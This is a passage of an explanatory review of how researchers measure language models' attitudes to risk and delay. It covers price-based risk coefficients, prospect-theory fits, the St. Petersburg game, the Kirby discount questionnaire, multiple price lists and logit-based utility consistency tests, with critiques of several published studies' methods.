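Even a rounded price is more precise than a switch row on the Holt-Laury list, where five safe choices are compatible with any price from $31 to $44 for this gamble. But like a switch row, a rounded price can hide or exaggerate small changes in r. If a model rounds to the nearest $5 and fine-tuning raises its r from 0.20 to 0.28, its price stays at $40. If r rises from 0.18 to 0.20, the price falls from $45 to $40 and the estimate jumps by 0.11. Rounding to the nearest $10 makes this worse, because the next prices below $50 are $40 and $30, which give estimates of 0.24 and 0.42.

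Repeating the question helps only if the model's answers vary between neighbouring round numbers, because then their average contains some information. Varying the prize is better. With a constant r, the unrounded price is always the same share of the prize, but rounding changes that share by a different amount for a $90 prize than for a $110 prize.

The conversion also assumes that the chooser ignores her wealth. Someone with $100 and an r of 0.5 who applies the utility function to her total wealth would pay up to $43.75 for a 50% chance of $100. If she already held the gamble, she would sell it for as little as $45.71. The formula above would convert her buying price to an r of 0.16. This is a problem for Zhu and colleagues' prompt, which mentions $100 of capital without making clear whether the model should take it into account.

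### When the price is the expected value

A model that prices a 50% chance of $100 at $50 could be risk-neutral, or it could be treating the question as a maths exercise. Hartley and colleagues gave GPT-4o 56 gambles that Tversky and Kahneman had used with 25 graduate students. The model's median price equalled the expected value to the nearest dollar in all but two gambles, and the students' prices were very different.

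| Chance of winning $100 | Students' median price | GPT-4o's median price | r implied by the students' price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $5 | −0.52 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | 0 |
| 50% | $36 | $50 | 0.32 |
| 75% | $52 | $75 | 0.56 |
| 95% | $78 | $95 | 0.79 |

Hartley and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a "risk-neutral rational agent". That goes too far, because their prompt told the model to think step by step about a gamble with explicit probabilities and payoffs, and the obvious step is to multiply each payoff by its probability. They also judge their method more accurate than the ladder, partly because its prices are closer to the expected value. But closeness to the expected value would show accuracy only if we already knew the model was risk neutral.

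Mikaelson and colleagues take the opposite view. They regard it as especially strong evidence of risk neutrality if a model maximises the expected amount of some good and there is no reason for extra units of that good to become more valuable. This is fair as a description of the model's answers.

The price can mislead researchers who use it to measure how a model makes other decisions. Fine-tuning might make a model much more cautious about investments while it still prices a 50% chance of $100 by multiplying. The price would remain at $50, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the training had changed nothing outside investments. Asking for a number without reasoning, as Zhu and colleagues did, makes calculation less likely but can't rule it out, since a model can multiply 0.5 by 100 without writing any steps.

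### Fitting prospect theory to a set of prices

The students' prices also show why one coefficient is often not enough. The students are risk seeking when the chance of winning is 5% and strongly risk averse when it is 95%. Other groups also give low prices when they are almost certain to win. In a Zurich experiment reanalysed in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), 179 people priced a 95% chance of 20 francs at 15.16 francs on average, below its expected value of 19 francs. Individual prices ranged from 1 to 20 francs.

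Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe such behaviour, replaces both the payoffs and the probabilities with subjective versions:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The value of a gamble is the sum of w(p) × v(x) over its outcomes. The exponents α and β set the curvature of the value function v. When they are below 1, each additional dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. Loss aversion, λ, is how much more heavily a loss counts than a gain of the same size when the two exponents are equal. The probability-weighting parameter γ describes how people distort probabilities. When it is below 1, they give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. When it is 1, there is no distortion, and α equals 1 − r for gains.

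Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates for people are 0.88 for α and, for gains, 0.61 for γ. With these values, a 50% chance gets a weight of about 0.42, and the theory predicts a price of about $37 for a 50% chance of $100, close to the students' $36. Most of the discount from the gamble's $50 expected value comes from the distorted probability, since the price would be about $45 with α = 0.88 and no distortion.

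To fit the theory, a researcher collects prices for many gambles and looks for the parameters that minimize the squared differences between the predicted and observed prices. A single price can't separate curvature from probability weighting. For example, a price of $42 for a 50% chance of $100 fits α = 1 and γ = 0.61 as well as it fits α = 0.80 and γ = 1. To separate the two, the researcher needs gambles with a range of probabilities.

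Measuring loss aversion requires mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. If a gamble has only losses, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies both the value of the gamble and the value of the sure loss that the chooser considers equally bad, so it cancels out. Hartley and colleagues suspect that this is why Ross and colleagues estimated λ much less precisely than the other parameters. Ross and colleagues write that they included mixed gambles, but they used 56 gambles, the same number as in the Tversky and Kahneman set, which has no mixed gambles.

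Hartley and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's parameters from 56 mixed gambles. The model's α was slightly below 1, and they could not distinguish any of the other parameters from 1, which amounts to pricing the gambles at their expected value. Describing a personality in the prompt moved the prices away from expected value. α rose with the described person's openness to experience (correlation 0.63), but no personality made GPT-4o risk seeking for gains.

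The fits in Liu and colleagues look poorly determined. For Llama 3 8B, λ ranges from 0.37 to 0.57 across four age groups of personas, but the groups with a lower λ generally have a higher β. The two nearly offset each other, so the fitted value of a $150 loss is between −129 and −143 in every group. The formula in their paper also compares the sure amount in dollars with the value of the gamble, without converting that value into dollars. If they fitted the theory this way, λ is partly a correction for the difference in units and doesn't measure loss aversion.

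This affects how to read the training experiment, in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both models to prefer statements that matched a persona's attitude to risk, then repeated the ladder with new personas. Llama's α changed by less than 0.01 for every type of persona, while λ changed by about 0.2. In the published abstract, they accordingly claim an improvement only for the loss-related parameters. Some of that improvement is probably real, because λ and β no longer offset each other. The value of a $150 loss went from about −127 to −153 for personas that were risk averse throughout, and from about −128 to −79 for those that were risk seeking throughout. But I can't justify calling this a change in loss aversion.

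### What happens when the gamble changes

Changing the gamble makes it easier to tell whether a model's price is a calculation or a preference. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 28 models and the St. Petersburg game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people offer only small amounts to play.

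Huang and colleagues asked each model for the most it would pay for the gamble, 10 times at a temperature of 0 and 30 times at 0.7, and took the median of its answers. Twenty-five of the 28 models gave a finite bid at temperature 0, and the median across models was $20. Twenty-six gave one at 0.7, and the median was $10. The bids look similar to people's, but some models may have copied theirs from the prompt, which included "10, 20, 100, etc." as example answers.

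The resemblance mostly disappeared when the game ended after 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if heads had not come up by then. This version has an expected value of exactly $21. Huang and colleagues define one category by a bid of exactly $21, although it also includes infinite bids. It contained 26 models at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 at a temperature of 0.

The shortened game never pays more than the original, and about once in a million games it pays less. Yet the counts at 0.7 imply that at least 11 models bid $10 or less for the original and more than $10 for the shortened version. No value of r can explain bidding more for the worse game. A model would answer this way if it reported the expected value when that was finite and a plausible small number otherwise.

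Models responded differently to other changes in the game. About half bid the maximum of $100 per game when told that they had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. Those bids would use up the full $10,000, but 100 games usually pay out less than $2,000 in total. When the prompt gave the player either $100 or $10,000, 13 models made bids at the limit, such as the player's entire wealth, and only five bid moderately more when the player was richer. Between four and six models, depending on the temperature, bid steadily more as the player's occupation changed from crop sorter to nurse to computer manager.

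Huang and colleagues did not give the same prompts to people, so they relied on earlier research for what counts as a human-like response. They also excluded models that could not work out the expected value of the original game, which tilts the sample toward models that calculate. Even so, when the prompt asked for the expected value before the bid, 23 of the 28 models still made a finite bid for the original game.

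In three pairs of Qwen models, each with a version from before and after instruction tuning, the tuned model bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons at a temperature of 0. Its pattern of responses to the altered games, however, stayed in the same category in 30 of 42 comparisons. A researcher who looked only at the bids would have found the tuned models more cautious and missed that most of them still responded to changes in the gamble much as before.

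## How is patience measured, and how patient do models appear?

Nearly all experiments on patience offer a choice between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, such as $50 today or $60 in a month. A model can answer most lottery questions by multiplying each payoff by its probability, but it can't calculate an answer here the same way, because the question doesn't include how much to discount a payment for a month's delay. The model has to get that from its training or from the rest of the prompt.

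### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

With a constant discount factor δ for each day of delay, a payment of A dollars in D days is worth

V = A × δ^D

today. Economists call this exponential discounting. The hyperbolic formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k is the discount rate. A higher k means less patience. If k = 0.01, $60 in 30 days is worth 60/1.3, or about $46, so the chooser takes $50 today.

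The two formulas make different predictions when both payments are delayed by the same amount, say another 180 days. With the same k of 0.01, $50 in 180 days is worth $17.86 today and $60 in 210 days is worth $19.35, so the chooser now prefers the larger payment. Under exponential discounting, the extra 180 days multiply both values by the same number, so the choice can't change.

People often change their choice in this way. Economists call it present bias, because people give extra weight to an immediate payment. To test for it, a researcher offers the same two amounts, separated by the same delay, once starting today and once starting months from now. Someone who takes the smaller payment in the near question but waits for the larger one in the far question shows present bias. Taking the money today isn't enough to show it, since an impatient exponential discounter would do the same.

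### The Kirby questionnaire

Kirby and colleagues designed a questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and more money later, and used it to compare people who were dependent on heroin with people who were not. Each item has an implied discount rate, at which the two payments are worth the same:

k = (later amount / immediate amount − 1) / D

One item offers $54 now or $55 in 117 days. The later payment is 1.85% larger, so k = 0.0185/117, or about 0.00016. Only a very patient person, with a k below that, would wait. Another item offers $25 now or $60 in 14 days. The later payment is 140% larger, so k = 1.4/14 = 0.1, and only a very impatient person would take the $25.

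The items come in three sizes of payment, with nine steps of k for each size. These are the nine medium-sized items:

| Now | Later | Delay in days | Implied k | Later amount ÷ immediate amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | $55 | 117 | 0.00016 | 1.02 |
| $47 | $50 | 160 | 0.0004 | 1.06 |
| $54 | $60 | 111 | 0.0010 | 1.11 |
| $49 | $60 | 89 | 0.0025 | 1.22 |
| $40 | $55 | 62 | 0.0060 | 1.38 |
| $34 | $50 | 30 | 0.016 | 1.47 |
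| $27 | $50 | 21 | 0.041 | 1.85 |
| $25 | $60 | 14 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| $20 | $55 | 7 | 0.25 | 2.75 |

Someone with a k of 0.013 takes the immediate payment in the first five rows and waits in the last four. To score a set of answers, researchers test candidate values of k, each the geometric mean of two neighbouring implied rates (the square root of their product). They keep the value that correctly predicts the most of the 27 answers. The consistency score is the share of answers that this value predicts correctly.

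*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four models and compares them with Kirby's human results. The two Qwen models had to reply with "now" or "later", and the default prompt told them they were a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. An alternative prompt described a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was in outpatient treatment.

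| Respondent | k | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin persona | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin persona | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% |

The models look far more patient than people. At their k of 0.0016, $100 in a year is worth $63 today, compared with $17 at the human controls' k of 0.013.

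Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude have the same score, 0.0016, but may not be equally patient. That score is the geometric mean of 0.0010 and 0.0025, and any model with a k between those two values receives it, even though $100 in a year is worth $73 at one end of the range and $52 at the other. Small differences between scores are also hard to interpret. Three of the 27 items, one for each size of payment, have almost the same implied rate of about 0.0025, and a single changed answer to one of them could move a model's score from 0.0016 to 0.0025, the same change that the heroin persona produced in Qwen3-8B.

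A more serious problem is that the ratio of the later amount to the immediate one rises from step to step along with the implied k in all 27 items, as the last column of the table of items shows. A model that ignores the delay and waits whenever the later payment is at least 20% larger would take the immediate payment in every item up to the 0.0010 step and wait in every other item. It would get a k of 0.0016 with perfect consistency. A low k on this questionnaire therefore does not show that a model discounts time at all.

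### Searching for the amount that changes the answer

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a more demanding method on the two Qwen models. For each item, they held the immediate payment and the delay fixed and varied the later payment, halving the remaining range after each answer, until they found the amount at which the model changed its choice. They called this amount the decision boundary and calculated a k from it. They searched no higher than 20 times the immediate payment.

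Qwen3-4B had a boundary in 26 of the 27 items. The median k from these boundaries was 0.018 and the mean was 0.076, compared with 0.0025 on the ordinary questionnaire. Both results can be correct, because the questionnaire only shows whether the boundary is above or below the amount in the item. If a model prefers $55 in 7 days to $20 now, its boundary could be $22, which gives a k of 0.014, or $54, which gives 0.24. But if a single k described the model, all the boundaries would give roughly the same k. Qwen3-4B's k values went as high as 0.657, so the hyperbolic formula with a single k doesn't describe its choices.

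Qwen3-8B had a boundary in only 8 items. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing boundary as extreme present bias (meaning a strong tendency to choose "now", not the near-and-far pattern described above). This is right for some cases. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. It mentioned the risk of inflation when rejecting a smaller offer in the same search.

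That interpretation can't be right for all the missing boundaries. With the heroin persona and written reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original items, but had no boundary in 14. So in at least nine of those 14, it was willing to wait for the amount offered in the questionnaire, which is never more than about three times the immediate payment. The more likely explanation for these is that it would have waited for almost any amount. In one answer, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, and described this as a way to practise impulse control. Missing boundaries of this kind mean extreme patience, the opposite of what Rios-Sialer and colleagues take them to mean.

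The persona itself had mixed effects. Kirby's heroin patients had a discount rate about twice that of the controls, and the persona raised both Qwen models' questionnaire scores by a factor of about 1.6 when they answered in one word. With written reasoning, the smaller model took the immediate payment almost regardless of the alternative, and had boundaries in only 3 items. The larger one wrote about recovery and building better habits, and mostly waited, although the real patients' choices were much less patient. It seems to have imitated how people write about addiction treatment, which is full of advice to delay gratification.

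A model's written reasoning didn't always determine its answer. Qwen3-4B explained why it would prefer $14 today to $280 in 19 days and then answered "later". On another item, it switched from "now" to "later" when the delayed payment rose from $924 to $925, but gave almost the same explanation both times.

### Why earlier models looked impatient

Three years earlier, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) had reported the opposite for OpenAI's models. Goli and Singh told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they were survey participants paid in tokens, and offered them a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number 1 to 36 months after that. The larger number corresponded to a yearly interest rate between 5% and 200%. At 50%, for example, the models could have 1,034 tokens for waiting one extra month or 3,375 for waiting three extra years. They placed the earlier payment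 a month away so that present bias would not affect the results, and swapped the order of the options in half of the questions.

GPT-3.5's willingness to wait depended on the length of the delay, not on the interest rate. It did respond to the amounts when both payments came at the same time, so it seems to have chosen by delay first and used the amounts only to break ties. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but required much higher rates than people do. It became more patient when it explained its reasoning first, though not as patient as people. Goli and Singh repeated the questions in 22 languages, and both models were more patient in languages like German and Mandarin, whose speakers can talk about the future without a future tense. Some researchers have reported that people who speak those languages also save more.

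The obvious explanation for the reversal is that the models have changed. Developers now train them much more heavily on mathematics and reasoning, and a model that calculates the return on waiting will probably choose to wait more often. The prompts also differed, and one about a survey participant paid in tokens may not elicit the same answer as one about a 35-year-old with a stable job.

But the two studies also compare the models with very different people. Kirby's controls had a k of 0.013, which means they required a return of about 475% to wait a year. Goli and Singh compare GPT with people in other experiments, whose yearly discount rates were all below 100%. For a model with a k of 0.0016, the equivalent return is about 58%, so the model is much more patient than Kirby's controls but could easily be less patient than the people in those other experiments.

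The imaginary model that ignores the delay and waits for any payment at least 20% larger would look about eight times as patient as the human controls on the Kirby questionnaire. But it would look less patient than a person with a yearly discount rate of 15% on Goli and Singh's 63 combinations of delay and interest rate, where it would wait in 31 and the person would wait in 45. I don't know of any evidence that GPT-4 or the newer models follow this rule, but because a single rule can produce both results, the reversal is weak evidence that models have become more patient. Giving old and new models the same questions would provide much better evidence.

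### Do the answers depend on the delay?

The imaginary model would fail a test that varies the delay and the size of the later payment separately. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ran a test of this kind on small and medium-sized open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. Most of their questions offered between $11 and $80 today or a larger amount, up to $85, after 7 to 180 days. They then fitted the formula

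P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

The premium is the fraction by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

A hyperbolic discounter who can have the smaller payment today is indifferent between the two payments when the premium equals kD. If we plot the premium against the delay D, the points where she is equally likely to choose either payment form a straight line from the origin with slope k.

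Most of the models produced nothing like this pattern. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the line sloped downward, meaning that the model's required premium shrank as the wait grew, which no discounting formula with a positive rate allows. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. Its required premium rose with the delay and included an extra amount for waiting at all, and the amounts differed depending on whether it reasoned first.

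Qwen3-4B's result contrasts with its answers to Tak and colleagues' lottery questions, where, also with reasoning, it followed expected value closely. A model can therefore answer sensibly about risk but not about delay. This matters for anyone who fine-tunes a model on risky choices and then looks for an effect on its patience. If the model's choices didn't depend sensibly on the delay before fine-tuning, a change in its fitted discount rate means very little.

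Tak and colleagues also asked the questions needed to test for present bias. Some questions offered the same pair of amounts today and in two weeks, in two and four weeks, and in four and six weeks. But their formula includes only the gap between the two payments, so it treats all three questions as identical. The Kirby questionnaire always offers the smaller payment immediately, and Goli and Singh always placed it a month away, so neither can test for present bias. It is still unknown whether language models have present bias in the strict sense.

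Larger models can at least take a stated deadline into account. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. In some versions, the model had to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the $20,000 in these cases, while Qwen3-4B did so only 24% of the time.

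The questions without a deadline are a better measure of patience, because following a deadline is a matter of comprehension. On these questions, Claude Opus 4.7 and several versions of Qwen3-4B mostly preferred to wait ten years. The choices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 depended mainly on the order of the options (position bias), so their averages are weak evidence of patience. Even the smallest ten-year payment amounts to a return of more than 18% a year, so a model doesn't have to be unusually patient to prefer it.

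### Lists that miss ordinary interest rates

Researchers can also measure patience with a multiple price list. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an eight-row list. Each row offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in row 1 to 13 cents in row 8. The models had to reply with the number of the first row in which they would choose the later payment.

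In row 2, the choice is between 19 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. Waiting the extra three weeks earns 5.3%, which compounds to about 143% over a year:

(20/19)^(52/3) − 1 ≈ 1.43

Anyone who takes the 19 cents is refusing a return of over 140% a year. Someone who would lend money at 5% a year and someone who would demand 100% would both choose to wait in row 2, so they get the same score. Detecting a yearly rate of 10% would require steps of about a tenth of a cent.

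Mazyaki and colleagues report discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95 for the three-week delay. If value fell at the same rate all year, $100 in a year would be worth only $41 today at a factor of 0.95, and less than three cents at 0.62. A score of 0.95 is the top of the scale, so the real discount rate of a model that reaches it could be anything from zero to 140% a year.

Lists for human subjects can have the same fault. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a list in which people choose between $6 in six weeks and amounts from $3 to $7 in five weeks. The largest amount below $6 is $5.75, and preferring it to $6 a week later means refusing a return of over 800% a year. Nearly everyone with an ordinary discount rate would therefore wait when offered $5.75 and take the earlier payment once it reached $6. The scoring formula then gives them a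 discount rate of zero.

Lists like these can still reveal very large changes. When Mazyaki and colleagues told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini moved across most of the available range. The other ten moved much less, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think about the future. Grok 3 and Gemma 3 27B gave the same row number every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers were scattered. We can't tell from a row number alone whether a fixed answer reflects a firm preference or just a number the model tends to produce.

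### Separating the ratio from the amount

People usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones. If a model treats a choice between $1,000 now and $2,000 later differently from one between $10 now and $11 later, the cause could be the ratio between the payments or the number of dollars. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, varied the two separately. They used eight ratios of the later to the immediate payment, from 1 to 100, and eight sizes for each ratio. For example, the pairs with a ratio of 2 range from $30 or $60 to $800 or $1,600. Combining these with 12 delays from one hour to ten years gave 768 prompts. They wrote most delays in days because "a year" might have associations that "365 days" does not.

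The indifference multiplier summarizes the answers for each delay. It is the ratio at which the model is equally willing to take the money now or wait, and is calculated by averaging the share of "now" answers over the eight ratios on a logarithmic scale. If a model takes the immediate payment at every ratio up to 2 and waits at every ratio from 5 up, its multiplier is the geometric mean of 2 and 5, about 3.16.

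Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, had an average multiplier of 2.67 and chose the later payment in 55% of its answers. Mráz and Shenk then tried to change its patience by adding to its internal activations a vector calculated from the difference between long-term and short-term answers to other questions. At the strongest setting, steering the model toward patience lowered the multiplier to 1.12 and raised the share of later payments chosen to 80%. Steering it in the opposite direction raised the multiplier to 8.34 and lowered the share to 36%. For a delay of ten years, the multipliers in the two directions differed by a factor of more than 56.

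The grid can clearly register large changes, but it is less useful for describing how patient the model is, because the multiplier of 2.67 is an average over delays from an hour to a decade. That multiplier corresponds to a k of 1.67 for a one-day delay and about 0.0005 for a ten-year delay. Mráz and Shenk also combine all eight payment sizes when they calculate the multiplier, so it doesn't show whether the model treats large sums differently, although the individual answers could.

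Their prompt also asks the model for advice rather than its own choice, since a user describes an offer and asks what to choose. This is closer to how people use language models, but the advice may not match the choice a model makes when the prompt offers the money to the model itself.

### When utility is curved

All these estimates of k assume that utility is linear, so that $100 is worth twice as much as $50. If utility is curved, the estimates are wrong. Suppose someone is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in a year. With linear utility, her discount factor for the year is 50/100 = 0.5. With square-root utility, which is the CRRA function with r = 0.5, it is √50/√100 = 0.71. The corresponding values of k are 0.0027 and 0.0011. If her utility is in fact curved this way, assuming linear utility overstates her impatience, because part of the reason she accepts $50 is that a second $50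 would add less to her utility than the first.

This could easily mislead someone comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the model discounts utility by a factor of 0.71 a year and is initially risk neutral, so it values $100 in a year at $71 today. If training on cautious investments raises its risk aversion, r, to 0.5 but doesn't change its discount factor, that value falls to $50. A researcher who asks only about delays would wrongly conclude that training had made the model less patient.

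Andersen and colleagues (2008) dealt with this by giving the same Danish adults lists of paired lotteries and lists of delayed payments, then estimating risk aversion and the discount rate together, with a single utility function for both sets of answers. The lottery choices mainly determine the function's curvature, and given that curvature, the delay choices determine the discount rate. The estimated discount rate was about 25% a year assuming linear utility, but about 10% with the joint method.

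The joint method depends on curvature being the same for risk and for delay. But r can also reflect a dislike of uncertainty, which is irrelevant to a choice between two certain payments. If someone turns down gambles for that reason, the method corrects too much and makes them look more patient than they are.

Andreoni and Sprenger's convex time budgets avoid lotteries altogether. The chooser divides a sum between an earlier and a later date, and each dollar she moves to the later date grows by a stated return R. With linear utility, she would put everything on one date. With CRRA utility, she splits the money so that

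later amount / earlier amount = (δ(1 + R))^(1/r)

where δ is now the discount factor for the whole gap between the dates. With a δ of 0.9 and a return of 25%, someone with an r of 0.5 would give the later date 1.27 times as much as the earlier one. With an r of 0.25, she would give it 1.60 times as much. One division of the money can't separate r from δ, but several divisions at different returns can, because r determines how strongly the split responds to the return.

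None of the delay studies discussed here estimates risk and time preferences together. Goli and Singh took the idea of paying in tokens from Andreoni and Sprenger, but their models chose between two fixed amounts and answered no lottery questions. At least one study has tried the convex budget on a language model. Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two dates, mainly to test whether its choices were consistent with one another.

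For the newest models, the correction may be small. Mikaelson and colleagues' results imply an r of about 0.07 for GPT-5.6, which would change the discount factor in the example from 0.50 to 0.52. For GPT-4.1, with an r of about 0.29, the corrected factor would be 0.61. However, if an r near zero only reflects a habit of calculating expected values, it can't be used to correct the discount rate.

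## Are a model's choices consistent enough to describe with a utility function?

Every estimate of r or k assumes that a model's answers come from one utility function, which is hard to check when the model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. If a model chooses portfolio A over portfolio B 60% of the time, we can't tell from that question alone whether it slightly prefers A or strongly prefers A but makes many random errors.

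Changing one option by a known amount can show how sharply a model chooses. If A's expected return rises by one percentage point, a model that chooses sharply between nearly equal portfolios might now take A 80% of the time, while a model with very noisy choices might take it 61% of the time. Choice sharpness, written κ, measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice.

### From token scores to utilities

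When a model answers with a single label, the softmax rule gives the probability of each label. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels the sum over the vocabulary:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((s_A − s_B) / τ)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (s_A − s_B) / τ

At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of choosing A therefore equal the logit gap.

Economists have used the same formula for human choices for decades. In McFadden's random utility model, a person's utility for option i is a systematic part V_i plus a random part ε_i, and she chooses the option with the higher total. She chooses A when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than V_A − V_B. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), their difference follows the logistic distribution, and so

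P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

The log-odds are then V_A − V_B, which has the same form as the logit gap. *Logic-Logit* (2026) traces this choice rule to Luce and Plackett and its random-utility explanation to McFadden. Buchanan and Foster prove that, across a model's whole vocabulary, drawing a token by softmax is equivalent to adding a Gumbel draw, multiplied by the temperature, to every score and choosing the token with the highest total.

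This is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any scores, including those of a model that chooses by label alone. It doesn't show that the scores measure how much the model values anything. For that, Buchanan and Foster need a further assumption:

s_i = κV_i + ζ

Here V_i depends only on the content of option i, and ζ is a constant that all labels in a prompt share, so ζ cancels in the logit gap between two options. If this assumption holds, the same two options should produce the same gap wherever they appear, which the experiment can test.

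The random part also means something different for people and models. For a person, it covers everything about the choice that the researcher can't observe. For a model at a temperature of 1, the software adds it when it draws the token, and the researcher knows exactly how large it is. At a temperature of zero there is no such draw, but *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits the same formula and interprets the random part as unobserved differences between questions. A low κ then means the utility formula predicts the answers poorly, even if the model would answer each question the same way every time.

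### Estimating κ and β

Buchanan and Foster described each portfolio by its expected return μ and the standard deviation of its return σ, a measure of how widely the return varies. One of their examples offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10% (A) or 12% with a standard deviation of 20% (B). They used the utility function

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

R is the average of the squared return. The quadratic risk parameter β is the penalty on it, so a positive β means risk aversion. For A, R is 100 + 25 = 125, and for B it is 400 + 144 = 544. B has 7 points more expected return and 419 more units of R, so a chooser prefers B if β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. (These units are for returns in percent. Writing 5% as 0.05 would multiply β by 100, and neither version is comparable with r.)

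Substituting this utility function into the logit gap gives

logit gap = κ × (difference in μ) − κβ × (difference in R)

Regressing the gap on the two differences estimates two slopes, κ and −κβ. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β. This removes κ, so a hesitant model and a decisive one can have the same attitude to risk.

Two of the tested models come close to this. β is 0.0048 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.0045 for Gemma 4 31B, and for both, B is worth about 5 points of return more than A. But κ is 0.16 for Llama and 1.48 for Gemma. Without label effects, Llama would choose B 69% of the time at a temperature of 1, and Gemma almost always would. Training that raised Llama's κ to Gemma's level without changing β would make it choose B, the riskier portfolio, much more often. A researcher who counted only safe choices would conclude that Llama had become less risk averse.

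For a commercial model whose scores are hidden, the researcher has to estimate the slopes from repeated answers, using maximum likelihood (choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable). Answers are most informative when the model is nearly indifferent. The information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A, so an answer at p = 0.5 carries about 25 times as much information as one at p = 0.99. Buchanan and Foster recommend a broad first set of questions followed by a second set close to the model's estimated point of indifference. In their own experiment, they asked all models of each type the same questions, which is less efficient but makes the models easier to compare.

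### Six tests of consistency

Seven open models and five commercial ones answered each question in a separate query with a single letter. The 170 portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster asked most questions twice, with the options in opposite orders, to remove the effect of position.

They scored each model on six tests before interpreting its β. A score of 1 is perfect.

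| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Puts all its probability on the labels offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity (dominance) | Gives more probability to a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
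| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a third portfolio, worse than both, joins the list | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect dominance scores are less impressive than they look, because a model passes whenever it gives the better portfolio a probability above one half. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between a 10% return with a standard deviation of 20% and an 8% return with a standard deviation of 25%. Its estimated κ and β imply that it would take the better portfolio only about 54% of the time, but it would still score 1 on this question. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that a model can choose a dominated portfolio some of the time and still pass their test, but this would be a serious failure for someone who lets the model pick investments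 at a temperature of 1.

Transitivity is a more demanding test, because the model answers each comparison without seeing the others. A model that chose at random in each comparison would score about 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest score, 0.857, so about one in seven chains were intransitive. Buchanan and Foster overlook this score when they give the range in their discussion as 0.957 to 1.000. Some of Haiku's failures may come from sampling, because with 25 answers per comparison, two nearly equal portfolios can easily end up in the wrong order.

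A model could hardly fail the continuity test. Buchanan and Foster took a portfolio that the model ranked below a reference portfolio and changed it step by step into one that the model ranked above the reference. The model passed if it preferred the reference at one step and the altered portfolio at another, so it would pass even if it jumped suddenly from strong rejection to strong preference.

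The models did worst on irrelevant alternatives, apart from the test with identical portfolios, where position decided most of the answers. Within a single prompt, softmax guarantees that the odds between A and B do not depend on C. But a prompt that lists C is a different text, and the model computes new scores for A and B when it reads it. The index is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

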